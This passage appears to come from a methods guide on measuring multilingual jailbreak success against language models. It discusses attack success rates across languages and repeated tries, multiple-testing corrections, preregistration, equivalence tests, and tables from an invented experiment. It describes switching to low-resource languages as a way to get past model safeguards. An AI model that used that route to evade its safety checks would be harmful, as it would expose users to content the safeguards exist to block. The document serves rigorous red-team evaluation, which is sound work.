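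A fair test of nine languages compares one try in each with nine tries in English. At temperature zero, repeating an English prompt gives nearly the same answer every time, so the tester needs a higher temperature or nine English paraphrases. If the nine languages still succeed more often, switching languages helps an attacker more than extra tries in English. The advantage could come from one language in which the model's safeguards are weak, or from different requests succeeding in different languages. The tester can tell which by looking at the success rate for each language.

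The ASR over several tries doesn't measure average vulnerability, even when every language gets the same number of tries. Suppose that in English 10% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, while in Swahili every request has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try. The single-try ASR is 10% in both languages, but after nine tries it is still 10% in English and 61% in Swahili. Answers vary more in low-resource languages, so a real comparison could show a similar gap. Testers should report the single-try rate as the effect of language and the several-try rate as a separate estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

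### Planning and reporting

Five languages, three models and three effects (instruction, request and interaction) make 45 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the 5% level would be 90%. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$ for $m$ tests, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. For example, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the first three limits are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The third p-value is above its limit, so only the first two results are significant.

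The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It would also accept the third result, so it suits an exploratory search through many languages. *evalci* applies either method to all the comparisons, not just those a researcher might want to report.

No correction can account for analyses that the tester tried but did not report. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a 2025 study that found someone free to choose the labelling model and its prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects. *Preregistration*, publishing a dated plan before collecting the data, removes much of that freedom. For this experiment, the plan should name the main contrast and its scale, the templates and languages, the number of answers per prompt, the judge, the treatment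 of invalid responses, the correction for multiple tests, and when data collection will stop. Testers can still run other analyses if they label them exploratory.

The plan should also state what would count as no effect, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. In an *equivalence test*, the tester sets a limit in advance, such as 5 points either way, and concludes that any effect is negligible only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within it. With 200 requests and 30% of outcomes changing, that interval extends about 6.4 points either side of the observed difference, so even a difference of zero would be inconclusive. An 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about 1,030 requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits fixed in advance and also compares two samples from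 the same unchanged model, where any "effect" must be an error. A tester could do this by running the English instruction twice.

The published results should include every cell, even the ones that turned out uninteresting. These are the rates for the invented experiment, with one template and 200 requests:

| Cell | Harmful answers | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE | 80 | 40% | 33.5% to 46.9% |
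| XE | 56 | 28% | 22.2% to 34.6% |
| EX | 104 | 52% | 45.1% to 58.8% |
| XX | 64 | 32% | 25.9% to 38.8% |

The effects need intervals of their own, because readers can't work out a paired interval from two separate rates. If 30% of outcomes also change for requests in X, and the changes in the two request languages are unrelated, the results are:

| Effect of translating the instruction | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
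|---|---|---|
| Request in English | −12 | −19.4 to −4.6 |
| Request in X | −20 | −27.1 to −12.9 |
| Average | −16 | −21.1 to −10.9 |
| Interaction | −8 | −18.2 to +2.2 |

The tester can report that translating this template weakened it for both kinds of request, but can't conclude that translation weakened it more for requests in X, because the interval for the interaction includes zero.
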